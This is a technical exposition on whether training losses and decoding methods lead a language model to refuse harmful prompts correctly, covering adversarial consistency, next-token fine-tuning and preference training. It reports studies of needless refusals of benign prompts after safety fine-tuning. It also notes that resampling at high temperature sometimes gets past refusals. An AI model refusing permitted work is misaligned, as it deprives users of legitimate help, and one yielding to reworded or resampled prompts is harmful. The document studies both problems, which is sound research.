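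The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(s)$ is bounded, so a badly misjudged essay adds at most 2 to the total loss. That total approaches 20 as $w$ grows, while no negative $w$ brings it below 96.9, so it is lowest at large positive $w$, where the rule makes 10 errors. But its slope at $w=0$ is also positive, so gradient descent that starts there moves to a local minimum near $w=-0.048$ and ends with 90 errors as well.

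The easiest fix here is to move the threshold. Under all four losses in the table, the harmful prompts score higher than the benign ones, so a classifier that refuses prompts scoring above $-0.2$ makes no errors. Moving the threshold is equivalent to adding an intercept to the model, which makes the model class large enough to separate the two types. It cannot fix a limited model that ranks the prompts wrongly.

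### Consistency within a class

Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of functions that a model can represent, and let $R^*_{\mathcal H}$ and $R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}$ be the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate risk within it. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, define a surrogate as *$\mathcal H$-consistent* if, for every distribution and every sequence $f_1,f_2,\dots$ in $\mathcal H$,

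$$R_\varphi(f_n)\to R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_n)\to R^*_{\mathcal H}.$$

The target is now the best model in the class, which may be far worse than the Bayes-optimal rule. In the example, the lowest risk in the class, $R^*_{\mathcal H}$, is 10%. Minimizing any of the four losses leads to a risk of 90%, so none of them is $\mathcal H$-consistent.

What goes wrong has a size, the *minimizability gap*:

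$$M_\varphi=\inf_{f\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E_x\big[C_{\eta(x)}(f(x))\big]-\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal H}C_{\eta(x)}(f(x))\Big].$$

The first term is the lowest risk that one model in the class can approach. The second is the lowest risk that can be approached when a different model from the class is allowed for each prompt. The gap is never negative, and it is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains all functions. For the logistic loss in the example, the first term is 0.678 nats per prompt. The second is zero because $w$ can be large and positive for the harmful prompts and large and negative for the benign ones, so the gap is 0.678. The corresponding gap for the error rate, $M_{01}$, is 0.10 here.

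Zhong develops *$\mathcal H$-consistency bounds*, which limit a model's excess error relative to the best in the class. They differ from $\mathcal H$-consistency in that they also apply to a model that only comes close to the minimum. The derivation follows the earlier one for unrestricted models. Suppose that, on each prompt, a convex increasing function $\psi$ of the excess error is at most the surrogate excess, where both are relative to the best that $\mathcal H$ can do on that prompt. Averaging over prompts and applying Jensen's inequality gives

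$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*_{\mathcal H}+M_{01}\big)\le R_\varphi(f)-R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}+M_\varphi.$$

If training finds the best model in the class, the surrogate excess is zero, but $M_\varphi$ remains. In the example the bound becomes $\psi(R(f))\le 0.678$, which for the logistic loss allows any error rate up to 99.6%, while the true error rate is 90%. With a gap this large, the bound barely constrains the model's decisions, however long it trains.

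When a class can give any single prompt any score, as this one can, the new bound is equivalent to the ordinary one, because on each side the gap and the best-in-class risk combine into the lowest risk of an unrestricted model. The new bounds add more when scores are limited. Suppose a model clips its scores to between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$. On a prompt with $\eta=0.6$, its best hinge loss is 0.9, while an unrestricted model can reach 0.8. The ordinary bound would always allow 10 percentage points of excess error, even though the model makes the right decision. Relative to the clipped class, the surrogate excess is zero and $\psi(t)=t/2$, so the new bound correctly allows no excess error.

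A developer cannot compute the gap without knowing $\eta$, but can sometimes detect it. If a larger model has a clearly lower logistic loss on held-out prompts, the smaller model's loss exceeds the minimum possible loss by at least the difference between the two. A linear classifier on frozen features seems more likely to have a large gap than a fully fine-tuned language model, although the theory does not give the network size needed to avoid one.

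### When an inconsistent loss does better

Consistency over all functions can even be a poor guide to the choice of loss. Zhong recounts experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which losses that were not consistent over all functions performed significantly better than one that was. The better losses had *realizable $\mathcal H$-consistency* relative to the class of linear models, a guarantee that covers only distributions on which some model in the class makes no errors.

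An example with three responses shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be a danger rating. Annotators want a refusal at $x=1$ (45% of prompts), a limited answer at $x=0$ (10%) and a full answer at $x=-1$ (45%). The score of each response is a linear function of $x$ with an intercept. If the scores are $2x$ for refusing, 1 for the limited answer and $-2x$ for the full answer, the right response always leads by at least 1, so the Crammer–Singer loss is zero. This loss is at least 1 whenever the model makes an error, so any model that brings it to zero makes no errors, even though the loss is inconsistent when no label has a majority.

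The calibrated hinge loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba, whose scores must sum to zero, fails here because it penalises every wrong response that scores above $-\frac12$. The limited answer is wrong at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, so it avoids a penalty only if its score is at most $-\frac12$ at both points. A linear score that is this low at both ends is also this low in the middle, where the limited answer is right. Let $b$ be its score at $x=0$. The lowest average loss is $0.55+0.8b$ for $b\ge-\frac12$, and it rises as $b$ falls below $-\frac12$. The loss is therefore smallest at $b=-\frac12$, where it averages 0.15. The model then never gives the limited answer and gets 10% of the prompts wrong. For the limited answer to have the highest score at $x=0$, $b$ would have to be positive, which would put the loss above 0.55.

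Both guarantees can sometimes hold together. Softmax cross-entropy is consistent over all functions, and minimising it also leads to no errors in this example. Multiplying the error-free scores by a large constant brings the loss close to zero, while the loss on each misclassified example is at least $\log 2$. For the deferral problem, Liu and colleagues cite recent surrogates that combine both properties. Zhang and Agarwal (2020) instead minimise the surrogate over a larger class of piecewise linear scores, chosen so that the result is as good as the best linear model.

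### Counting errors on reworded prompts

Let $B(x)$ be the set of allowed wordings of a prompt $x$, including $x$ itself. The *adversarial 0-1 loss* is 1 if the model makes the wrong decision on any wording in $B(x)$, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the adversarial error rate. The usual surrogate replaces the count with the worst loss over the same set:

$$\varphi_B(x,y,f)=\sup_{x'\in B(x)}\varphi\big(y f(x')\big).$$

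If the model refuses one wording in $B(x)$ and answers another, it makes an adversarial error whichever label is right. A harmful user could send the wording the model answers, and a benign user might happen to send the one it refuses.

The theory comes from general classification, where $B(x)$ contains all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Applying it to prompts requires choosing how to measure distance, such as by the number of changed characters or the distance between numerical representations of the text. Convex losses fail regardless of this choice, because the proof needs only one alternative wording. Most of the positive results assume points in Euclidean space, so they apply to numerical representations but not directly to text.

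### Why every convex loss fails

Meunier and colleagues prove that no convex margin loss is consistent for the adversarial error rate. In the counterexample, everyone sends the same prompt $x_0$ and half of the senders are harmful, so $\eta(x_0)=\frac12$. A model that treats all wordings alike is wrong for half of the senders, and no model can do better, so the lowest adversarial error rate is $\frac12$.

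For any $f$, the adversarial surrogate risk is at least the ordinary risk at $x_0$, and convexity gives

$$\tfrac12\varphi(f(x_0))+\tfrac12\varphi(-f(x_0))\ge\varphi(0).$$

Now let $f_n$ give $x_0$ the score $1/n$ and every other wording the score $-1/n$. For a decreasing loss, the worst wording is $x_0$ for a benign sender and any other wording for a harmful one. The loss is $\varphi(-1/n)$ in both cases, so the surrogate risk of $f_n$ is also $\varphi(-1/n)$, which approaches the lower bound $\varphi(0)$ as $n$ grows. But $f_n$ refuses $x_0$ and complies with the other wordings, so its adversarial error rate is 1 for every $n$.

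With the logistic loss and $n=100$, the surrogate excess is only 0.005 nats, but the adversarial error rate is 100%, compared with an optimum of 50%. The function that scores everything exactly zero minimises the surrogate and achieves this optimum because it complies with every wording. Only models near the minimum fail, not the minimiser itself, so the sequence version of consistency matters here.

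The unshifted sigmoid loss fails for the same reason. When $\eta=\frac12$, its expected value is the same for every score, so scores near zero are as good as any others.

This failure can occur even when no prompt in the data is ambiguous. Suppose half of the population sends a harmful prompt $x_1$, the other half sends a benign prompt $x_2$, and both prompts have $m$ among their allowed wordings. Without rewording, the labels are certain and a model can classify both prompts correctly. Once rewording is allowed, any decision on $m$ is wrong for one of the two groups, so the lowest adversarial error rate is $\frac12$. As $n$ grows, a model that gives $m$ the score $1/n$ and every other wording $-1/n$ again approaches the surrogate optimum, but its adversarial error rate remains 1.

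Choosing the threshold after training can help here too. With any threshold above $1/n$, the model complies with all wordings and the error rate falls to $\frac12$. Frank mentions a similar result by Li and Telgarsky (2023), who bound the adversarial error for convex losses when the threshold can vary.

### A corrected claim about calibration

Published work has mistakenly treated calibration at each prompt as enough for consistency over a population. In a 2020 conference paper, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama studied linear models and concluded that a loss calibrated for the adversarial 0-1 loss is also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample, and Bao, Scott and Sugiyama withdrew the claim in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020). Calibration implies consistency only with an additional assumption, called minimizability,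 that makes the gap zero. For ordinary losses, this assumption holds for the class of all functions but can fail for a restricted one. With rewording, it can fail even for the class of all functions. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, a model can avoid adversarial errors on either prompt alone but not on both.

The corrigendum also corrects the definition of calibration. The original definition compared a model's conditional risk with the lowest value over all models and inputs, instead of the lowest value at the same input. The main results, including the theorem that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models, still hold with small changes.

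That theorem is easy to see for linear models. If the weights have length 1, moving $x$ by at most $\gamma$ changes the score by at most $\gamma$, so the adversarial loss is 1 exactly when the margin $y f(x)$ is at most $\gamma$. At $\eta=\frac12$, a score of zero minimises the expected value of a convex loss, but it is an adversarial error for both labels. A score above $\gamma$ or below $-\gamma$ would be an error for only one. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with perturbations of up to 0.1. After training with a shifted hinge loss, 10.4% of the points were close enough to the boundary for a perturbation to change the decision, compared with 1.2% for a shifted ramp loss, which is bounded and non-convex, although the hinge classifier had the lower ordinary error rate.

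Meunier and colleagues also object that the other two groups use a version of the 0-1 loss that counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under this convention, convex losses would fail even without rewording. At a single prompt with $\eta=\frac12$, a score of zero minimises every convex margin loss but would have an error rate of 1. This failure would contradict the standard theorem on classification calibration, so the convention is unsuitable for studying consistency. The dispute does not affect the counterexample with scores of $\pm1/n$, because none of its scores is zero.

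### Losses that push scores away from zero

A loss can avoid the failure if, at $\eta=\frac12$, it makes a score of zero worse than a score far from zero. As before, let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest conditional risk that any score can approach. Frank cites a 2024 theorem, proved with Niles-Weed, which states that a continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero for large margins is adversarially consistent if and only if

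$$H(\tfrac12)<\varphi(0).$$

Convex losses violate this condition because their expected value at $\eta=\frac12$ is never below $\varphi(0)$. The shifted sigmoid loss, $\varphi(s)=1/(1+e^{s-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$, satisfies the condition. For $\tau=1$, the loss at zero is 0.731, but the average of $\varphi(s)$ and $\varphi(-s)$ approaches 0.5 as $|s|$ grows. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(0,1-s/\rho))$, also satisfies it, since the loss is 1 at zero but the average is $\frac12$ at $s=\rho$.

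This helps because a model near the minimum expected surrogate loss must make the same decision on all wordings of a prompt. If a model makes different decisions on two wordings, one has a score of zero or below, which gives a loss of at least $\varphi(0)$ when the sender is harmful. The other has a positive score, which gives a loss of at least $\varphi(0)$ when the sender is benign. The expected surrogate loss is therefore at least $\varphi(0)$, whatever $\eta$ is. For the shifted sigmoid loss this bound is 0.731, while large scores of the same sign on all wordings bring the loss close to 0.5.

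Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated, but could not prove that they are consistent. The later theorem proves consistency for models that can represent any function. But the loss is non-convex and, like the ordinary sigmoid loss, is hard to train with because its gradients are small on confident errors.

### When convex losses still work

Convex losses can be adversarially consistent for particular distributions. The simplest case is a population on which some model makes no adversarial errors, because no wording is available to both harmful and benign users. The surrogate loss is then at least $\varphi(0)$ on each adversarial error and the lowest possible surrogate risk is zero, so the adversarial error rate is at most the surrogate risk divided by $\varphi(0)$. For example, if the logistic risk is 0.02 nats, the adversarial error rate is at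 most 2.9%.

For other distributions, Frank recovers the prompt-by-prompt analysis with a minimax theorem. If an adversary may move each prompt by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest adversarial error rate equals the lowest ordinary error rate on the hardest distribution of prompts the adversary can produce. Let $\eta^*$ be the probability of harm under that distribution. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the adversary moves every prompt to $m$, so $\eta^*=\frac12$ even though all the original labels were certain.

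For distributions with a density, a consistent convex loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the best rule is *unique up to degeneracy*. This means that if two rules are optimal, so is any rule that matches them wherever they agree. Equivalently, $\eta^*=\frac12$ has probability zero under some hardest distribution.

Suppose benign and harmful prompts are equally common, and a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 1 for harmful ones. Without rewording, the lowest possible error rate is 31%. An adversary who can move the feature by $\varepsilon=0.3$ shifts the means to 0.3 and 0.7, which raises that rate to 42%. Convex losses remain consistent because $\eta^*=\frac12$ still holds only at a single point, which has probability zero. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the two distributions coincide, $\eta^*$ is $\frac12$ everywhere, and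 consistency fails.

Frank calls the original counterexample atypical, which is fair for a population concentrated on one ambiguous prompt. But the normal example shows that failure requires only enough rewording to make the two groups indistinguishable. Whether real prompts are close to being indistinguishable in this way depends on which rewordings the metric allows.

### How fast does the adversarial error fall?

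Consistency alone gives no rate. Frank's 2025 results are, to the author's knowledge, the first to bound the excess adversarial error for the surrogates that are most common in adversarial training. If $\eta^*$ is always at least $\alpha$ away from one half and $H(\frac12-\alpha)<\varphi(0)$, then

$$\text{excess adversarial error}\le\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess adversarial surrogate risk}}{\varphi(0)-H(\frac12-\alpha)}.$$

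The proof maps each prompt to its place in the hardest distribution and uses the model's score there. If the decision at that place is already wrong, the ordinary bound applies. The difficult case is when the decision there is right but the decision on some other wording is wrong. If the score at the new place is far from zero, the worst wording has a much higher loss. If the score is near zero, it is far from the best score because $\eta^*$ isn't close to one half. The surrogate has an excess either way, and choosing the boundary between these two cases to balance them gives the constant $(3+\sqrt5)/2\approx2.62$.

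| Loss | Condition on $\eta^*$ | Excess adversarial error per unit of surrogate excess |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin | none | at most 5.2 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau=1$ | none | at most 11.3 |
| Logistic | at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 | at most 20 |
| Logistic | at most 0.4 or at least 0.6 | at most 130 |

In the last row, a surrogate excess of 0.002 nats allows 26 percentage points of excess adversarial error, while the best ordinary bound under the same condition on $\eta$ allows 2 points. Part of the difference comes from the proof. For the $\rho$-margin loss, an earlier result has a factor of 1 instead of 5.2, and Frank leaves open how good the other constants are. It is also unclear which populations of prompts satisfy the condition, because an adversary can create ties that the original data lacks.

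A further bound covers convex losses whenever the best rule is unique up to degeneracy, even if $\eta^*$ comes arbitrarily close to one half. The bound weakens as more of the hardest distribution lies near $\eta^*=\frac12$. Even if none of it does, an excess logistic loss of 0.002 nats would allow about 15 points. The theorem therefore proves convergence, but its numerical bound gives little assurance at realistic losses.

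### Limited models and rewording together

Real classifiers face both problems at once, and the positive results do not simply combine. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous surrogate is consistent in this setting for linear models, generalised linear models or networks with one hidden layer. This doesn't contradict the theorem about shifted losses, which applies to the class of all functions. Within a restricted class, minimising the surrogate can select the wrong model, as in the example with 90 errors.

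Awasthi and colleagues' positive results assume that some model in the class attains the surrogate's minimum. Under this and some further conditions, the $\rho$-margin loss is $\mathcal H$-consistent for linear models, and the version that takes the worst loss over all perturbations is $\mathcal H$-consistent for one-layer networks. In their simulations, many calibrated losses were not consistent when the assumptions failed. But Bao and colleagues' simulations suggest consistency on two datasets that do not meet the conditions for linear models, so those conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

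Zhong finds a similar split for quantitative bounds. For most common classes, the worst-case versions of convex losses and of the sigmoid loss have no informative bound relative to the class, but the $\rho$-margin loss does. The thesis also derives smooth adversarial variants of cross-entropy. In its experiments, these were more accurate than TRADES, an established adversarial training method, on both unmodified and perturbed inputs. Frank leaves open whether the 2025 bounds for unrestricted models can improve the bounds for restricted ones.

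## Does imitating good answers token by token minimise harm?

The guarantees so far do not cover a chatbot that writes its own refusals, because it has no score to compare with a threshold. Developers often teach such a chatbot to refuse by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate example answers (demonstrations). In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, for example, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals that GPT-4o wrote.

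A language model produces one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let $\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ be the probability it gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss on a demonstration $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which is multiclass cross-entropy at every position, with the vocabulary as the set of labels.

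### What the best model imitates

Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so the loss equals $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is cross-entropy with whole answers as the labels. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers $x$ with $y$. As with three labels, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $\pi$, so a model that can represent any distribution minimises the loss by giving each answer as often as the demonstrators do.

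The model distribution $\pi$ that minimises expected next-token cross-entropy matches the distribution $p$ of demonstrated answers, including the harmful ones. If 2% of the demonstrated answers are harmful and the model samples its answers at random from $\pi$, its harm rate is also 2%. A model that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero, so next-token cross-entropy is not Fisher consistent for the harm rate unless the demonstrations are harmless. Removing harmful demonstrations helps because it changes $p$.

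For refusal accuracy, suppose each demonstrator refuses exactly the prompts they would label harmful. The probabilities of all possible refusals then add up to $\eta(x)$. Training teaches the model this probability, but whether the model refuses also depends on the *decoding* method, which turns next-token probabilities into text.

### Sampling copies disagreement

Suppose 70% of labellers would refuse a prompt. A perfectly trained model that samples its answers refuses 70% of the time and agrees with a new labeller with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. A model that always refuses would agree with probability 0.70.

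In general, sampling makes the wrong decision with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. For the 1,000 prompts in the running example, this gives about 133 errors instead of 91. Half of the 133 are missed harms and half are needless refusals. The missed-harm rate rises from 23% to 33%. Sampling never makes more than twice the minimum number of errors, because $2\eta(1-\eta)\le 2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$.

Developers can make sampling less random by lowering the *temperature* $T$. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first token settles the decision, a temperature of 0.5 increases refusals of this prompt from 70% to 84% and agreement to 64%. A temperature of 2 reduces refusals to 60%. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token.

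### When the most likely answer is the wrong decision

Removing the randomness from decoding doesn't always give the majority decision. Suppose the demonstrators use six refusal phrasings, each with probability 0.1, and one compliant answer with probability 0.4. They refuse 60% of the time, but the compliant answer is the most likely single answer, so a decoder that searched for the most likely answer would comply every time.

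Greedy decoding may still refuse. If all six refusals start with the same token, that token has probability 0.6 and greedy decoding chooses it. If three start with "I" and three with "Sorry", each opening has probability 0.3 and greedy decoding complies. Real refusals can have very uniform openings. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I".

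More search can make the decision worse. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete one. If all the refusals start with the same token, a search with two beams keeps both that token and the first token of the compliant answer. If the refusals then diverge, each has probability 0.1, so the search returns the compliant answer, which has probability 0.4.

A decoder for refusal accuracy has to add up the probabilities of all refusals and compare the total with the probability of compliance. Lu and colleagues compute such a sum over a fixed list of refusal phrases, although they use it to monitor training. A decoder could also cover phrasings that are not on a list by sampling many answers, classifying each as a refusal or not, and returning one from the majority group. This is the plug-in method again, so a developer who considers a missed harm nine times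 as bad as a needless refusal could have the model refuse whenever more than 10% of the samples are refusals.

With this decoder, next-token cross-entropy is Fisher consistent for refusal accuracy. Grouping answers into refusals and compliance cannot increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the excess logistic loss of the implied refusal probability is at most the excess cross-entropy $\Delta$ of the whole answer. The earlier logistic bound then gives

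$$R-R^*\le\sqrt{2\Delta}.$$

The bound assumes exact refusal probabilities and a classifier that recognises every refusal. With $m$ samples from a perfectly trained model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected excess error on any prompt to $1/\sqrt{em}$, or about 6 percentage points for 100 samples.

### Which decoder suits which goal?

*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) analyses decoding as a question of surrogate consistency. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum answer length $L$, and a model whose next-token probabilities converge to the true ones for every answer prefix. The decoder can only query the model's probabilities. It is consistent for a target loss if its expected loss approaches the lowest achievable value as those probabilities converge.

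One of their target losses stands for finding a correct answer. This *N-gram Hamming loss* counts the windows of $N$ consecutive tokens in which the output $\hat y$ differs from the demonstrated answer $y$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L-N+1}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_{i:i+N-1}\ne y_{i:i+N-1}\}.$$

With $N=1$ the loss counts wrong tokens, and with $N=L$ it is 1 unless the whole answer matches. The best output maximises the sum of the probabilities of its $N$-token windows. For the other goal, generating text like the demonstrators', the target loss is the cross-entropy of the decoder's distribution over whole answers.

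Neither target is refusal accuracy. In the example with six phrasings, the compliant answer scores best on exact match. When the loss counts wrong tokens, the best output can be one that no demonstrator gave. Suppose every answer has two tokens, the refusals share the first and differ in the second, and the compliant answer shares no tokens with them. The best output is then the refusals' first token followed by the compliant answer's second token. It has an expected 1.0 wrong tokens, compared with 1.2 for the compliant answer and 1.3 for each refusal. A model that minimised this loss would apologise and then give the harmful instructions.

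The table gives Trauger and Tewari's results for their two goals. The last column is an inference from the argument above.

| Decoder | Matching the demonstrated text | Reproducing the distribution | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | for some distributions | only if answers are certain | for some distributions |
| Sampling, $T=1$ | only for uniform or certain answers | always | only if $\eta$ is always 0, ½ or 1 |
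| Sampling, other $T>0$ | only for uniform or certain answers | only for uniform or certain answers | only if $\eta$ is always 0, ½ or 1 |
| Majority of many samples | not in general | not in general | in the limit |

Sampling cannot minimise the expected matching loss, because any chance of a suboptimal output raises it. Reproducing a distribution requires randomness, since a deterministic decoder gives some demonstrated answers probability zero and so has infinite cross-entropy. Changing the temperature has a milder effect. The excess cross-entropy grows in proportion to $1/T$ as $T$ approaches zero, and at high temperatures the loss approaches that of uniformly random text.

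Trauger and Tewari also prove that no decoder can find the best-matching output for every distribution in time polynomial in the answer length. When all next tokens are equally likely, any branch the decoder has not checked could contain a better output, so it has to check nearly all of them. Greedy decoding and its extension *lookahead*, which picks the most probable continuation of several tokens at once, are not guaranteed to find the best output, and looking further ahead can even turn a right output into a wrong one. In simulations with randomly generated Markov chains, lookahead decoding missed the output with the fewest expected token errors about 10% of the time, even when the sequences were short and the probabilities were far from equal.

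This negative result does not extend to the choice between refusing and complying. The bound for the majority decoder doesn't depend on answer length, because sampling can estimate the total probability of a group of answers without finding the most likely one. The decoder needs many samples per prompt, however, and a small error remains when the two groups have nearly equal probability.

A chatbot can also use one decoder to decide whether to refuse and another to write the answer. Howard and colleagues' method first decodes a few tokens greedily. If they match a known refusal opening, the system continues greedily and returns the result. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples normally. Across seven models at a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, while this method preserved 98.3% and added at most 4.3% to the median response time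 for other prompts. The gain matters most when a user can retry. With ordinary sampling, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts a model refused greedily got a coherent non-refusal in at least one of ten attempts. The method preserves a greedy refusal whether or not it is correct.

Even greedy decoding is not fully repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the models it tested changed their refusal decision across random seeds on 5–12% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 12–24% at temperature 1. Part of the variation at temperature 0 came from the model that judged the answers.

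### The difficulty of learning over whole answers

*On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) quantifies how impractical a consistent loss can be when the outputs are sequences. It studies a quadratic surrogate that scores each of $k$ possible outputs, and computes how small the surrogate's excess must be to guarantee an excess of at most $\varepsilon$ on the metric. For exact match, this threshold is $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens, so guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.1 would require a surrogate excess below about $10^{-97}$.

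If the metric depends only on whether the output falls in the right one of $b$ equal-sized groups, the required accuracy is $\varepsilon^2/(4b)$. For two groups, such as refusals and compliant answers, it is 0.00125. This holds only if the model gives all outputs in a group the same score. With unrestricted scores, the required accuracy again shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, even though wording within a group doesn't affect the metric.

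An inconsistent surrogate can then be the better choice. Osokin and colleagues consider a metric that weights exact match by 0.4 and the right group by 0.6. A surrogate that gives all outputs in a group the same score cannot guarantee an excess below 0.2, but for looser guarantees it can require exponentially less accuracy than the consistent surrogate.

Next-token cross-entropy avoids the factor $k$, since the bound $\sqrt{2\Delta}$ does not depend on the number of answers. However, $\Delta$ sums the excess loss over all tokens. An excess of 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens gives $\Delta=2$ and a bound of 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To guarantee at most 20 percentage points of excess error at that length, the average excess per token would have to be at most 0.0001 nats.

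Answer length need not matter if the model class contains the demonstrators' distribution. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, for a finite class of $|\Pi|$ models and $n$ demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and demonstrated distributions over whole answers is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $10^{40}$ models, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound puts the learned refusal probability within 14 percentage points of the demonstrators' on average.

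*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that if a class does not contain this distribution, then in the worst case the squared distance that any next-token prediction algorithm reaches exceeds the best in the class by a factor at least proportional to answer length. Decisions about whether to refuse could suffer because they contribute little to the loss. Predicting perfectly whether a demonstrator refuses lowers the loss by at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats per answer, while improving each of 200 tokens by 0.01 nats lowers it by 2 nats. A model without the capacity to do both would therefore reduce its loss more by improving its wording than by learning when to refuse.

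### Needless refusals after fine-tuning

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning made the two larger models respond safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. It also made the models refuse benign prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". On OR-Bench, a collection of 1,319 such prompts, the three models refused 28%, 66% and 41%, even with greedy decoding.

Fisher consistency does not rule this out, because it concerns prompts from the training distribution. The demonstrations paired harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with answers, but included few benign prompts that look harmful, so the loss hardly constrains what the model does on those. Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals to similar gradients, meaning that a training step that makes refusal more likely on a harmful prompt has much the same effect on a similar-looking benign one.

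But missing data is not the whole explanation. Adding 250 benign prompts of this kind from the XSTest benchmark to the training data only reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on those same prompts from 34% to 26%. A model that had minimised the loss would have answered nearly all of them, so incomplete training or limited capacity probably contributed. Training the models beforehand to separate their internal representations of the two kinds of prompt worked better, reducing refusals on OR-Bench to 17%, 29% and 15%, with little loss of safety in the larger models and a gain in the smallest.

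In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of benign demonstrations affects needless refusals. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 from which other developers had removed most refusals. One run used harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Another replaced the Alpaca instructions with 248 benign prompts, made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful prompts and keeping the rest of the wording.

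| Share of prompts | Before | With Alpaca | With matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems refused (GSM-8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmful-looking benign prompts refused (OrBench-H) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched prompts prevented most needless refusals of maths problems but led to more missed harms. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings needless refusals below the original level, but their figures for this model are above that level on all five benign benchmarks. When they gave the benign demonstrations zero weight, the model refused every matched prompt. The loss rewards this, since a model that always refuses imitates such data perfectly.

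Both groups counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model as judge instead, because phrase matching misses some of the refusals of fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on their style. This undercounting alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in the table, but it could explain smaller differences between models.

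Developers can also choose which of a model's own answers it should imitate. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each benign prompt that resembles an attack and keeping one that is not a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, yet 9% of the prompts produced no usable answer. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, the model would refuse all four times on only 0.1% of them. Needless refusals must therefore be concentrated on particular prompts. The filter discards the prompts that the model refuses most consistently, which are the ones where a compliant demonstration would be most useful.

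## Does preference training rank safe answers first?

Annotators often find it easier to pick the safer of two answers than to write a safe one. In preference training, an annotator compares two answers to a prompt $x$ and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. The model learns a score $h(x,y)$ from these comparisons and ranks a pair correctly if the winner has the higher score.

The metric is the *misranking rate*, the share of comparisons in which the scores contradict the annotator's choice. It is a count with no useful gradient, so developers usually minimise the logistic loss of the score difference instead:

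$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\,(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l))}\big),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the scale of the scores.

### Reward models and DPO

The *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952 assumes that every answer has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If a safe answer's reward is 2 higher than a harmful one's, annotators choose the safe one 88% of the time.

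Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages, which Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Developers first fit a reward model $r$ to the comparisons with the logistic loss. They then train the chatbot $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler term penalises departures from a reference model $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually the chatbot before this training. The best unrestricted policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

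*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

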